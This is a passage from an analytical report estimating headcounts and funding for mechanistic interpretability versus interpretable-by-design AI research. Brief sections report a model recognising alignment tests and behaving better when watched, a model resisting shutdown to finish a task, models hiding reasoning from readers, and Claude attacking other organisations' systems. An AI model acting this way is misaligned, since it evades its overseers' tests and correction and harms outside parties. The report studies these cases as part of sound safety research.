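Many of these people do not reverse-engineer networks. Data attribution is about training data, and work on human inductive biases is about learning. Some lie detectors use only a model's outputs. The agendas on monitoring concepts and on activation engineering together have 70–200 FTEs, and some definitions of the field exclude this concept-based work.

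The four most clearly mechanistic agendas are reverse engineering, sparse coding, causal abstractions and model diffing, and their estimates sum to 170–360 FTEs. Some researchers are listed under more than one of them. Leo Gao is under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, and Atticus Geiger is under both reverse engineering and causal abstractions. If the reverse-engineering figure already included everyone in the three smaller agendas, the total would be only 100–200. The 2025 review therefore supports an estimate of 100–360 FTEs for mechanistic interpretability, and McAleese's 118 is near the bottom of that range. One would expect the review's estimate to be higher, because its method can include DeepMind's team and university researchers.

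The sum also leaves out some relevant people. Transluce, one of the organisations in McAleese's interpretability table, builds AI tools that explain other AI systems. Arb Research puts that agenda, at 15–30 FTEs, in the catalogue's "Make AI solve it" section, so it is not among the fourteen agendas counted.

### From "Safety by design" to "Safety by construction"

None of the three reviews has an entry for building interpretable models. The closest category is "Safety by design" in the 2024 review, which the team described as "Figuring out how to avoid using deep learning". Its one full entry is "cognitive software", a project with 1–10 FTEs at Conjecture, an investor-backed company. Conjecture planned to build large systems from small "cognitive programs", develop a training procedure that would let people understand what a model knows at each step, and eventually emulate parts of human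 reasoning. The training procedure would be interpretable by design, but the programs would be so only if their designers defined the intermediate results in advance and could check them.

Conjecture's entries in the other reviews show how much its headcount estimate depends on how the reviews classify its work. The 2023 review listed an earlier version of the plan, "Cognitive Emulation", under "Theory" with "11?" FTEs. The 2025 review gives no estimate and puts the company on a list of organisations with no public output that year, though it notes that these organisations are otherwise active. The sequence of 11, then 1–10, then no estimate is as consistent with a team of constant size that stopped publishing as with the end of a research programme.

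In 2025 the heading "Safety by construction" took over, for approaches that seek assurances about a system's outputs. It contains three agendas:

| Agenda | FTEs in 2025 | Place in the 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | "Control the thing", 10–50 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | A cross-reference under guaranteed-safe AI |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | "Control the thing", 1 |

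These add up to 12–115 FTEs, against 1–10 for "Safety by design" a year earlier. This increase of about tenfold overstates the growth of by-design research, because the team had moved existing agendas under the later heading from another part of the list. The same agendas had 11–51 FTEs in 2024, so only the upper end rose much.

The new heading is a poor substitute for interpretable architectures. Within guaranteed-safe AI, only the work on readable world models counts as by-design research. That work was prominent in Leech's 2023 description, but the papers in the 2025 entry are mostly about verifying software and plans. The Scientist AI agenda, associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is to build models that predict and explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. The lack of goals is supposed to make these models safe, but they can be as hard to read as any other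 model. Brain-like AGI safety is largely the work of one researcher, Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain implements social instincts in the hope of giving future AI something similar. Understanding the brain's circuits would not make the resulting AI readable.

Using the heading as the by-design figure would give a ratio between 3 (384 divided by 115) and 78 (934 divided by 12). Neither extreme has much to do with interpretable models, and the two would support opposite conclusions about how neglected by-design work is.

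### By-design work under other headings

The reviews include some scattered research that does fit the definition. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, by David Baek and colleagues, is the training-method paper that Arb Research lists under "Other interpretability". It proposes a change to the loss, the quantity a network learns to minimise. If the researchers' time on this paper is counted anywhere, it is included in the 384–934.

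Gradient routing is a less clear case. It controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that a given ability ends up in a known place. The 2025 review lists it under "unlearning", the removal of unwanted knowledge from models, because developers can delete the part that holds a dangerous ability. Deciding in advance where a network will store an ability also makes the network easier to understand, although that may not be the main reason for doing it.

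The largest by-design entry is in the "Miscellaneous" part of the 2024 review. It has 10+ FTEs, at least as many as the top of Conjecture's range. Its researchers want to automatically extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in an architecture whose behaviour they can formally verify. The plan resembles the work of Tegmark's group, where Peter Park, one of the people named in the entry, had been a postdoctoral researcher. Like Tegmark's row in McAleese's table, the entry belongs partly to mechanistic interpretability and partly to by-design work.

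The 2025 review no longer includes that entry. It now lists Tegmark among those working on guaranteed-safe AI, and puts papers he co-wrote under reverse engineering and sparse coding. A group that might have supplied most of the by-design total in 2024 therefore adds nothing visible to it in 2025, although there is no sign that its research changed.

All three reviews omit Guide Labs, the only clearly by-design organisation in McAleese's interpretability table, and Conjecture is not among that table's interpretability organisations. Since the reviews and the table barely overlap on such a small group, there are probably other by-design organisations that neither includes.

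The 2025 search terms make such omissions likely, because someone writing a paper on concept bottlenecks has little reason to mention "AI alignment" or "AI safety" in its title or abstract. Leech wrote in the 2023 review that he had not looked for the "notable amount" of work by academics who don't describe it as alignment.

### Invented titles in one entry

Soon after the 2025 review came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a design consultancy that pays for its own safety research, reported errors in the company's entry. The links to its three papers worked, but the titles matched no real paper. The entry also cited a critique of the company's approach, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not exist and whose web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter thought a language model had made these up and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research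 has since corrected the titles. The team says that people wrote the review and that it used language models only for single, simple tasks, such as extracting details from papers and final formatting. It says it checked the results closely.

At least one other entry still has mistakes. The entry on synthetic training data credits a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and colleagues, but another part of the review credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The synthetic-data entry also contradicts its own list of researchers, which includes Wichers. Leech warned in 2023 that the first review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. A reader of the 2024 edition found that its spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, which would inflate any total taken from it.

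The episode shows that invented material could pass through the team's checks and the outside reviews. It doesn't show that a language model produced the FTE estimates, and the commenter, who listed the faults in AE Studio's entry in some detail, didn't object to its figure of 15 FTEs. A false title is much easier to catch than a false headcount, because anyone can follow the link and compare. The FTE figures have no source to compare them with, so an error would be noticed only if someone who knew the group's size happened to read the entry and wrote in, as Altair did. No single reader could do that for an agenda such as sparse coding, which is spread over dozens of groups.

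## Team sizes inside AI companies and insiders' estimates of the field

Leaders of interpretability teams at AI companies know the size of their teams, so their statements can replace some of the outsiders' guesses. Such statements are rare, and the most precise date from 2024. Some cover one team, others a company's wider safety staff or the whole field. Hardly any concern interpretable-by-design models.

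### Anthropic's team up to June 2024

There are no headcounts for the early years. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability first at Google and then at OpenAI. The two of them left OpenAI to start Anthropic with others, and in 2021 they turned from image networks to language models. Amodei doesn't say how many people worked with Olah at OpenAI. The closest thing to a figure for 2020 is podcast host Robert Wiblin's description, five years later, of the whole field as "a handful of researchers".

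Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short notes. It had hired 10 of them during 2023 and more since. If nobody left, the team had at most seven members at the start of 2023 and at least doubled that year. By 13 June 2024 it had 18 members and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). Filling those posts would have brought the team to at least 25.

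Most of the advertised posts were for engineers because the work had outgrown small experiments. To find features in its models, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of recorded network activity into random order, which at one stage took days. Anthropic also said that team members often switch between research and engineering. Counting only researchers would therefore mean dividing individual people's time, and the figures of 17 and 18 are better read as counts of everyone on the team.

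These figures help test the two ways of filling in earlier years in McAleese's organisation count. The interpretability team probably had seven people or fewer in 2022, but assuming constant size gives 40 and assuming straight-line growth gives about 11. For 2024, straight-line growth gives about 30. Both methods overestimate the team's size in the early years because it grew slowly at first and then quickly.

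McAleese's estimate of 40 for 2025 could be right for interpretability alone. The team would have had to slightly more than double between June 2024 and 2025, about the same growth as in 2023.

### A figure of 50 with no source

A wiki lists Anthropic's interpretability team as having 50 people in December 2025, but notes that the number has no published source. Anthropic's website describes the team's research but doesn't give a headcount.

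Growing from 18 people to 50 in eighteen months would mean roughly doubling every year. A size of 50 is believable for a team that had just grown at that rate and whose company was "doubling down on interpretability," in Amodei's words. But 35 or 60 would be believable too, so the number's plausibility is no evidence for it. It may have come from someone with inside knowledge, or from a misreading of the April 2024 notes, in which 50 refers to the entire field and appears one sentence before the size of Anthropic's team.

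Counting 50 people at Anthropic instead of 40 would change little. The organisation count would have 128 people on mechanistic interpretability and 4 on interpretable-by-design AI, and the ratio would rise from 29.5 to 32. The greater danger is that once two or three other pages have copied the figure, it will look as though several sources agree.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has published a headcount only for a larger group that includes its interpretability researchers. In August 2024, a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of recent work by the company's safety researchers, asked how many people were on the teams concerned. The reply was that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed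 to make a model fail).

The same post reported growth of 39% in 2023 and a further 37% by August 2024. At those rates, the group would have had about 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023 and 16 to 26 at the start of that year. McAleese's constant figure of 30 fits the ranges for August 2024 and the end of 2023, but it is too high for the start of 2023 and probably for earlier years.

The best available indication of the size of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is that eight people signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Nanda, Engels and colleagues speak for the team. Some members may not have signed, so eight is closer to a minimum than to a headcount. DeepMind planned to start one part of the team, its applied interpretability group, with two people, Arthur Conmy and one new hire. The organisation count lists all of DeepMind's staff under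 another heading, and adding these eight would raise its mechanistic total from 118 to 126.

The size of OpenAI's team is harder still to estimate. Amodei says only that DeepMind and OpenAI "have some interpretability efforts" and urges both to devote more resources to them. He is not a neutral source, because he was writing as the head of a competitor that hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

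### Fifty positions and a couple of hundred people

The best-known estimate of the whole field comes from those same April 2024 notes, in which Olah and four colleagues wrote that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions focused on" mechanistic interpretability. They gave the figure at the start of a notice about job openings, to explain why Anthropic's hiring plans mattered to people considering a career in the field. Anthropic had 17 of the roughly 50 positions, a large part of the job market.

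The estimate counts full-time positions focused on the topic, so it probably excludes a professor who spends a fifth of her week on circuits or a student doing a three-month project. Anthropic doesn't say whether it includes doctoral students who work on nothing else, and it doesn't list the employers or explain its method. Still, its team was well placed to guess, since it competed for the same recruits as every other team. Its own staff made up a third of the total, so any large error has to be in the other 33 positions.

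Assuming straight-line growth, McAleese's table gives 53 people for 2024, close to the total of 50 that Anthropic's own figures imply. But the table puts about 30 of them at Anthropic and 23 elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's figures imply 17 and 33. Arb Research's 2024 review gave "100+" FTEs for reverse engineering alone. Arb called that entry a catch-all, and it could include academics who hold no dedicated position, which may account for much of the difference.

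In 2025, Wiblin gave a larger number in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda that he recorded that July. He wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier "to hundreds today". Readers could easily mistake this for Nanda's own estimate. In the interview, Nanda says that the field has "fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people". He mentions this as a disadvantage relative to neuroscience, which has had far more people for far longer.

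Taken literally, the two insiders' figures imply that the field quadrupled in fifteen months, from 50 in April 2024 to 200 in July 2025. No team with published numbers grew that fast. Much of the gap must arise because Nanda counted people, while the Anthropic authors counted full-time positions. The difference could include many of Nanda's own trainees. *Neel Nanda*, his profile on the website of the training programme MATS, says he has worked with about 60 of its participants. Someone who spent a few months under his supervision and then wrote up the results counts as a person in the field but may never have held a position in it.

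The longer trend is less dramatic. If "a handful" means five people and "hundreds" means 200, the field roughly doubled every year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, it would have had about 80 people in April 2024. The estimate of 50 jobs fits reasonably well if there were also about 30 students and part-time researchers. This only shows that the figures can be reconciled, since a different reading of "a handful" would change the result.

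Insiders' estimates support at most a range for mid-2025, from about McAleese's 118 FTEs to around 200 people. Neither insider gives a figure for interpretable-by-design research, so their estimates alone cannot give a ratio between the two fields.

### Counting names on papers

When a company publishes no headcount, the number of people named on its papers can serve as a substitute. The April 2024 notes provide a test of this method because they include both the team's size and the names of the people who wrote each item. Thirteen people wrote the nine items. If all of them belonged to the team, counting names would have found 13 of its 17 members, or about three quarters.

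The same method works badly on a single large paper. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together. One turns another model's internal activity into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The paper has 20 authors, and correcting for the missing quarter would suggest a team of about 26.

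There are two reasons to distrust that answer. The only affiliation on the paper is "Anthropic", so some of the 20 may belong to other teams. Anthropic said in 2024 that the borders between its teams were porous and that interpretability researchers collaborated closely, especially with the alignment team. The list may also omit team members. Of the 13 people who wrote the 2024 notes, only Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey are among the 20, and the list doesn't show whether the other ten had left, changed teams or were busy with a different paper.

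Counting authors over a whole year would include people who missed any one paper, but it would also include more outsiders and everyone who left during the year. Even the team's own publication, *Circuits Updates*, includes work by people who aren't staff. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool there for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, and Ayonrinde led the project as a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program. An author list also can't be converted into FTEs, because someone who spent a week on the work is listed the same way as someone who spent a year.

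### Interpretable models inside the companies

AI companies also do some by-design research, mostly in the same teams. Anthropic announced an "Interpretability Architectures Project" in the April 2024 notes. Olah and Adam Jermyn explained that some parts of the standard language model made their work harder. One was layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal activity and complicates tracing which component caused what. The team had tried for years to remove it. It had also concluded that the softmax linear unit, its earlier attempt to make single neurons readable, was the wrong approach. The new working group would look for better designs and work with the people who train Anthropic's models.

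Anthropic did not state the group's budget or headcount, but said that it would be smaller than the three main interpretability teams, which worked on dictionary learning (the search for features), attention and circuits. This gives a rough upper limit of three members, if each of the 17 people belonged to exactly one of the four groups and the new group was smaller than each of the others. The group could have grown later, since the notes invited applications for it, and some members could have come from the team that trains the models.

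The by-design count is small enough that three people would greatly change the ratio between the two fields. If three of the 50 positions in April 2024 were for work on interpretable architectures, the remaining 47 would give a ratio of about 16 to 1. If none were, and nobody else held a by-design position, the ratio would be undefined.

OpenAI's main contribution is its work on weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025. The researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. This often left a circuit small enough for a person to follow. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Larger models improved that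 trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

Like other sparse training, the work belongs to both categories, since training the models is by-design research and finding the circuit for quotation marks is reverse engineering. The paper's purpose favours the by-design category because the models exist only to be understood. However, existing counts would tend to put the researchers under reverse engineering, since Arb Research lists Leo Gao, the lead author, under both reverse engineering and sparse coding.

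The paper has six authors. The organisation count puts OpenAI's staff under a different heading, so all six would be additions to it. Suppose, generously, that each worked on the project full time:

| Where the six authors go | Mechanistic | By design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mechanistic | 124 | 4 | 31 |
| Half of each person's time on each side | 121 | 7 | 17.3 |
| All by design | 118 | 10 | 11.8 |

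How this one paper is classified affects the ratio more than adding DeepMind's whole interpretability team, which would raise it only from 29.5 to 31.5.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a cost for this research. Headcount gives a sense of its scale, with perhaps three people at Anthropic in 2024 and up to six at OpenAI in 2025. Both figures are limits derived from indirect evidence, and they describe different years, so their sum is not a total for either year.

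### New priorities, same staff

A team can move away from mechanistic interpretability without any change in staff. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that over the past year DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They had turned to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judging methods by whether they help on a measurable task. They say this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, because the new approach is broader, and that they don't much mind what their team is called.

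Their leading example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour appeared to have dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers measured how the network's internal activity differed between prompts that resembled a test and prompts that resembled real use, then subtracted that difference. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given at the time of the announcement, Nanda (2025) points out that aiming for near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

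The method works on the network's internals, so it meets Nanda's one-line definition of the field as using a model's internals to understand it. A stricter definition would exclude it because it does not trace a computation. Another of Nanda's examples meets neither definition, because members of his mechanistic interpretability team did the work without looking inside the network. In Wiblin's interview, he describes how the team investigated a model that had resisted being shut down. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused. It had been told to finish a set of maths problems and took the shutdown for an obstacle. Once the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the model stopped resisting.

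Whether DeepMind's headcount fell in 2025 therefore depends on how people are counted. A count by team name shows no change, while a count by what people do would move some or all of the eight authors out of mechanistic interpretability. Arb Research did much the same in its agenda count, where it listed Nanda under five other headings. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that DeepMind's wider safety team now focuses more on putting its methods into production. This makes counting harder still, because someone who maintains a working monitor may no longer be doing research at all.

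Anthropic's change affects many more people. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had historically been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and the names of its three main groups in 2024 reflected that aim. Over the year to December 2026, the team shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now tries to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

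Part of the reason is that written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so people who read only the text may miss more. Real incidents, including Claude's attacks on other organisations' systems, have also created demand for investigators who can establish what a model was responding to when it acted.

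Lindsey doesn't say how many people still trace circuits, so we can calculate only the limits of the effect. If McAleese's 40 FTEs at Anthropic all belong to the interpretability team and all still count as mechanistic, the ratio stays at 29.5. If none of the 40 still count, the mechanistic total falls to 78 and the ratio to 19.5. If half still count, the ratio is 24.5. The number of people building interpretable models is the same in each case, so the ratio could fall after 2025 without any growth in by-design research.

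The timing is also uncertain. Both teams announced in December a change that had taken place over the preceding year. A headcount series based on the announcement dates would show sudden drops at the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, although people probably moved from one project to the next a few at a time.

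## Grants and public money

Charities and public agencies usually announce a grant's recipient, purpose and amount, so their spending on interpretability is easier to trace than what AI companies spend on their own teams. The public record still has large gaps and covers mechanistic interpretability much better than interpretable-by-design research.

### One grant in four steps

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has more grants on record in this area than any other charity, and it also funded Arb Research's 2025 catalogue. The charity's database covers far more than AI. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, a copy of one entry, lists 2,625 other grants, for purposes that include air quality and housing. Estimating funding for mechanistic interpretability from such a database requires selecting the relevant grants, assigning each to a category, spreading multi-year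 awards over their years, and splitting awards that cover several topics.

A search for "interpretability" finds a $737,000 grant to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, led by Atticus Geiger, because the word is in the recipient's name.

Open Philanthropy's entry for the grant lists its purpose as interpretability research, course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. Geiger works on causal abstraction, which tests whether a trained network implements a simpler causal model, so the grant counts as funding for mechanistic interpretability.

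Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) dates the $737,000 grant to September 2024, and the grant runs for two years. If spending began that month and continued evenly, the group would spend $122,833 in 2024 (four months), $368,500 in 2025 (twelve months) and $245,667 in 2026 (eight months). A total based on announcements would count all $737,000 in 2024.

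The fourth step depends on what the total is meant to cover. A total for the whole field can include the full amount, since research, teaching and mentoring all support the field. A total for research alone has to exclude teaching and mentoring, but the entry doesn't list the cost of each activity. If a third of the money went to research, the research share for 2025 would be about $123,000. The same grant can therefore add $737,000 to one estimate of a year's funding and only a sixth of that to another, depending on choices that usually go unexplained.

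### Ten Open Philanthropy grants

David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University has received the most awards. Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 over two years, apparently in November 2022, following a grant from that April. It gave the laboratory another $116,072 (*Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023) and renewed its support with $1,095,017 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

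The largest single award was Open Philanthropy's commitment of $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, for the work of Nora Belrose and the researchers she would hire. Open Philanthropy also gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* lists a $743,500 award in April 2025 for a group led by Christopher Potts, who works on causal abstraction.

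Other grants show why the second and fourth steps are difficult. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* lists $1 million for the three topics in its title, with no breakdown. The $230,000 grant to Leap Labs, a startup, was mainly for "model agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that work on any model regardless of its structure. Such methods may reveal nothing about a particular network's internal computation, in which case they count as post-hoc explanation.

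The third is for by-design research, though its title doesn't show this. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* records $100,000 in March 2023 for a project led by Alex Tamkin to develop a neural network architecture that would be easier to interpret than existing ones. Classifying grants by title would put it with the mechanistic work.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Category |
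|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | 4 years | Mechanistic |
| Northeastern (Bau), 2024 | $1,095,017 | 2 years | Mechanistic |
| Stanford (Potts) | $743,500 | Not given | Mechanistic |
| Geiger's group | $737,000 | 2 years | Mechanistic |
| Northeastern (Bau), 2022 | $562,128 | 2 years | Mechanistic |
| Northeastern, 2023 | $116,072 | Not given | Mechanistic |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Not given | Mechanistic |
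| Harvard | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Several topics |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Not given | Mechanistic or post-hoc |
| FAR.AI (Tamkin) | $100,000 | Not given | By design |

The seven clearly mechanistic grants total $5.97 million, 60 times the one by-design grant. Counting the Harvard and Leap Labs grants in full would raise the mechanistic total to $7.2 million and the ratio to 72. The list omits at least the April 2022 grant to Bau. A second by-design grant of the same size would halve the ratio.

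One much larger grant could outweigh all those in the table. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records $23,648,000 over two years, from May 2025, for the training programme where Nanda has supervised many participants. MATS covers alignment, interpretability and governance. If a third of the money went to interpretability, that would be $7.9 million, more than the seven mechanistic grants combined; a tenth would be $2.4 million. The funder files the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search limited to its AI category would miss it. Longterm Wiki also marks its copy of the entry as having failed a source check, which is another reason to leave the amount out of the total until it is confirmed.

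### Five funding lines that add up to $4.6 million

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* tried to record funding for each research agenda. Its team hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, but admitted that this "proves to be hard". Five interpretability entries give an amount in dollars for 2023–24:

| Entry | Estimated FTEs | Publicly announced funding |
|---|---|---|
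| EleutherAI | 6 | $2,642,273 |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | $737,000 |
| Timaeus | 10+? | $700,050 |
| Leap Labs | 1–10 | $425,000 |
| Simplex | 1–10 | $74,000 |
| **Sum** | | **$4,578,323** |

EleutherAI accounts for more than half of the sum. Its figure matches Open Philanthropy's grant for Belrose's research to the dollar, so it covers interpretability alone, not the organisation's whole budget. The review names six other funders of EleutherAI, including the cloud company CoreWeave and the software company Hugging Face, but the figure leaves out whatever they gave.

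The amounts are also awards rather than spending, and much of the money was for later years. EleutherAI's grant covers four years, so at most half of it, $1.32 million, can fall in 2023 and 2024. Only four months of the grant to Geiger's group fall in that period, which comes to about $123,000. Even if the other three organisations spent all their money by the end of 2024, the five together spent at most $2.6 million of these awards in the two years.

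The five lines, however, leave out most of the field. Funding for reverse engineering, which has more than 100 FTEs, is listed only as "N/A. Millions." The entry for sparse coding is the same with a question mark added, and concept-based work has no figure at all. EleutherAI's grant comes to about $110,000 a year for each of its six FTEs. At that rate, 100 people would cost $11 million a year, although AI companies pay many of them from their own funds. The five lines also omit Bau's two grants from 2023 and 2024 and the Harvard grant, which would raise the amount awarded from $4.6 million to $6.8 million.

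A sixth line, in pounds, covers a research group led by Andrew Saxe that studies how networks learn. It lists funding of ">£25,000" for an estimated 10–50 FTEs. £25,000 would be at most £2,500 per person, so the group must have had other money. The review lists the Wellcome-Beit Prize and a Sir Henry Dale Fellowship among the group's funding sources, and says that only part of the research concerns safety.

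These lines are also the best itemised evidence of grants from two smaller charitable funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF is the only funder named for Simplex, so it presumably gave the full $74,000. Timaeus received $700,050 from SFF, the funding platform Manifund, and EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, but the review doesn't break this down by funder.

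EA Funds also supported Leap Labs. Open Philanthropy gave $230,000 of the $425,000, and some of the remaining $195,000 may be equity investment, since two venture investors are on the same list. EA Funds therefore gave between almost nothing and $895,000 across these lines. The review also lists the Long-Term Future Fund as a supporter of reverse engineering and sparse coding, again without amounts.

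### A $9 million window into large models

The largest public award for mechanistic interpretability, among those with known amounts, is the $9 million that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in 2024 for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University led by Bau. Universities can seldom afford the computers needed to run the largest language models, and the commercial services that run them don't show their internal computations. The project hosts large open models on shared machines and provides software that lets researchers elsewhere inspect and change the models' internal computations. It also trains students and researchers to use the system.

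The project counts as mechanistic because it gives people access to the internals of networks that others have already trained. Unlike Geiger's grant, this one pays largely for infrastructure. NSF expects users from medicine, linguistics and the social sciences, some of whom will have little interest in reverse engineering. The $9 million is therefore a poor measure of how many interpretability researchers the agency supports.

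The amount announced was also more than the government had committed at first. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, which reproduces the federal record, shows an initial obligation of $1,609,400 in May 2024. The obligation had grown to $6,191,643 by August 2025, and the project runs until April 2028. Someone who checked the database in 2024 could have reported $1.6 million for the same award that was listed at $9 million in the press release.

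The $9 million NSF award comes to $2.25 million a year if spread evenly over four years. By the same method, Open Philanthropy's grants to EleutherAI, Bau and Geiger's group came to about $1.6 million in 2025, or $2.1 million with all of Harvard's included. The NSF award may therefore have provided more that year than those grants combined.

The project also relies on DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois that NSF funds separately from the project's own budget. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes one such payment, for DeltaAI and an older machine. Adding the $9.8 million would overstate funding for mechanistic interpretability because many other projects share these computers, but leaving it out slightly understates the cost of the research.

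NSF's $9 million, the money for Timaeus and Simplex, and the seven clear grants from Open Philanthropy bring the mechanistic total to $15.7 million. That is 157 times the by-design total, which is still the $100,000 for Tamkin's project. This ratio reflects which grants are easy to find more than how funders divide their money.

### Public money for interpretable models

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded interpretable models on a much larger scale before most of the grants above were awarded. Its four-year Explainable AI programme began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes eleven teams that developed explainable systems for analysts who search large collections of images and video and for operators who direct autonomous vehicles. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

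Of the programme's three strategies, only "interpretable models" falls wholly on the by-design side. It covered methods that learn structured or causal models, such as Bayesian rule lists, which a team including Cynthia Rudin had developed. "Model induction" was post-hoc explanation, which treats a finished model as a black box and infers a simpler one from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does. "Deep explanation" was partly by-design, because some of the work changed a network's layers or training so that it would learn features people could understand. The rest trained a second network to write explanations of the first.

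The team at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, built networks with an explicit structure that people could follow and also produced post-hoc explanations. Its contract would have to be split between these two kinds of work, but Gunning and Aha give no budget for either.

Another team, led by Charles River Analytics, ran a project called CAMEL under a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. The team searched inside a trained network for concepts that a user had defined, then included or removed those concepts to see how the network's behaviour changed. It used the results to build a causal model of the network. This was concept-based mechanistic research, so the contract belongs mostly under mechanistic interpretability, although the project began three years before Olah coined the term.

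The CAMEL contract allows a rough guess at the size of the programme. If all eleven teams received $8 million each, the total would be $88 million, and if a third of that paid for interpretable models, they would account for $29 million. Only 16 of the programme's 48 months fell after the start of 2020, so about $10 million of that would count towards the period since then. Adding this amount to the by-design side would lower the ratio from 157 to between 1 and 2. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even a quarter of the $10 million would far exceed the $100,000.

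A count restricted to language models would leave out almost all of this money, because the teams worked on images, video and autonomous control. A series that starts in 2020 would also leave out the contracts if it assigned money by award date, since they were awarded in 2017. If it assigned money by when it was spent, they would be the largest by-design item in the first two years.

National science agencies also support interpretable models through ordinary university grants, including grants to Rudin's group at Duke University. These grants are hard to find in a database because a project to build a readable model that predicts seizures, for example, might have only medical terms in its title. Rudin has noted the same difficulty with papers. The by-design total of $100,000 excludes these grants, so it is a minimum and probably well below the true figure.

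The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) seeks formal guarantees about what AI systems produce, as the guaranteed-safe agenda does. It therefore counts as neither mechanistic interpretability nor interpretable-by-design research, though it could be mistaken for a large by-design investment. Only work on readable models of the world would count as by-design research, and without a breakdown of the funding, the safest estimate for that work is zero.

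### Calls and awards in 2026

The largest new source of public money for alignment, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, covers too many fields to give a figure for interpretability. The project launched in July 2025, and AISI announced its first 60 grants in early 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total as £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, and reports more than 800 applications. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one of at least eleven research priorities, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. Nothing suggests that AISI divided the money equally among these priorities, but if it had, interpretability would have received at most £2.5 million.

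AISI describes three of the projects, and none of them reverse-engineers a network. One applies economics to controlling AI, and another applies physics to training networks. The third, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, is Scientist AI, which AISI calls "safe-by-design". One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. Like other programs built from model calls, Scientist AI would count as interpretable by design only if LawZero can show that the text reflects what the parts compute. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives £1 million as the largest grant, so counting Scientist AI would add at most that much to the funding for interpretable-by-design AI.

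The Alignment Project's funding is also easy to count twice. Its partners include ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. An estimate that added AISI's £27 million to the funders' total giving would count those contributions under both the donor and the fund.

AISI first said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. AISI's *Grants* describes two other schemes, a Challenge Fund with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 and a set of 20 grants for making society more resilient to AI risks. Neither is specific to interpretability.

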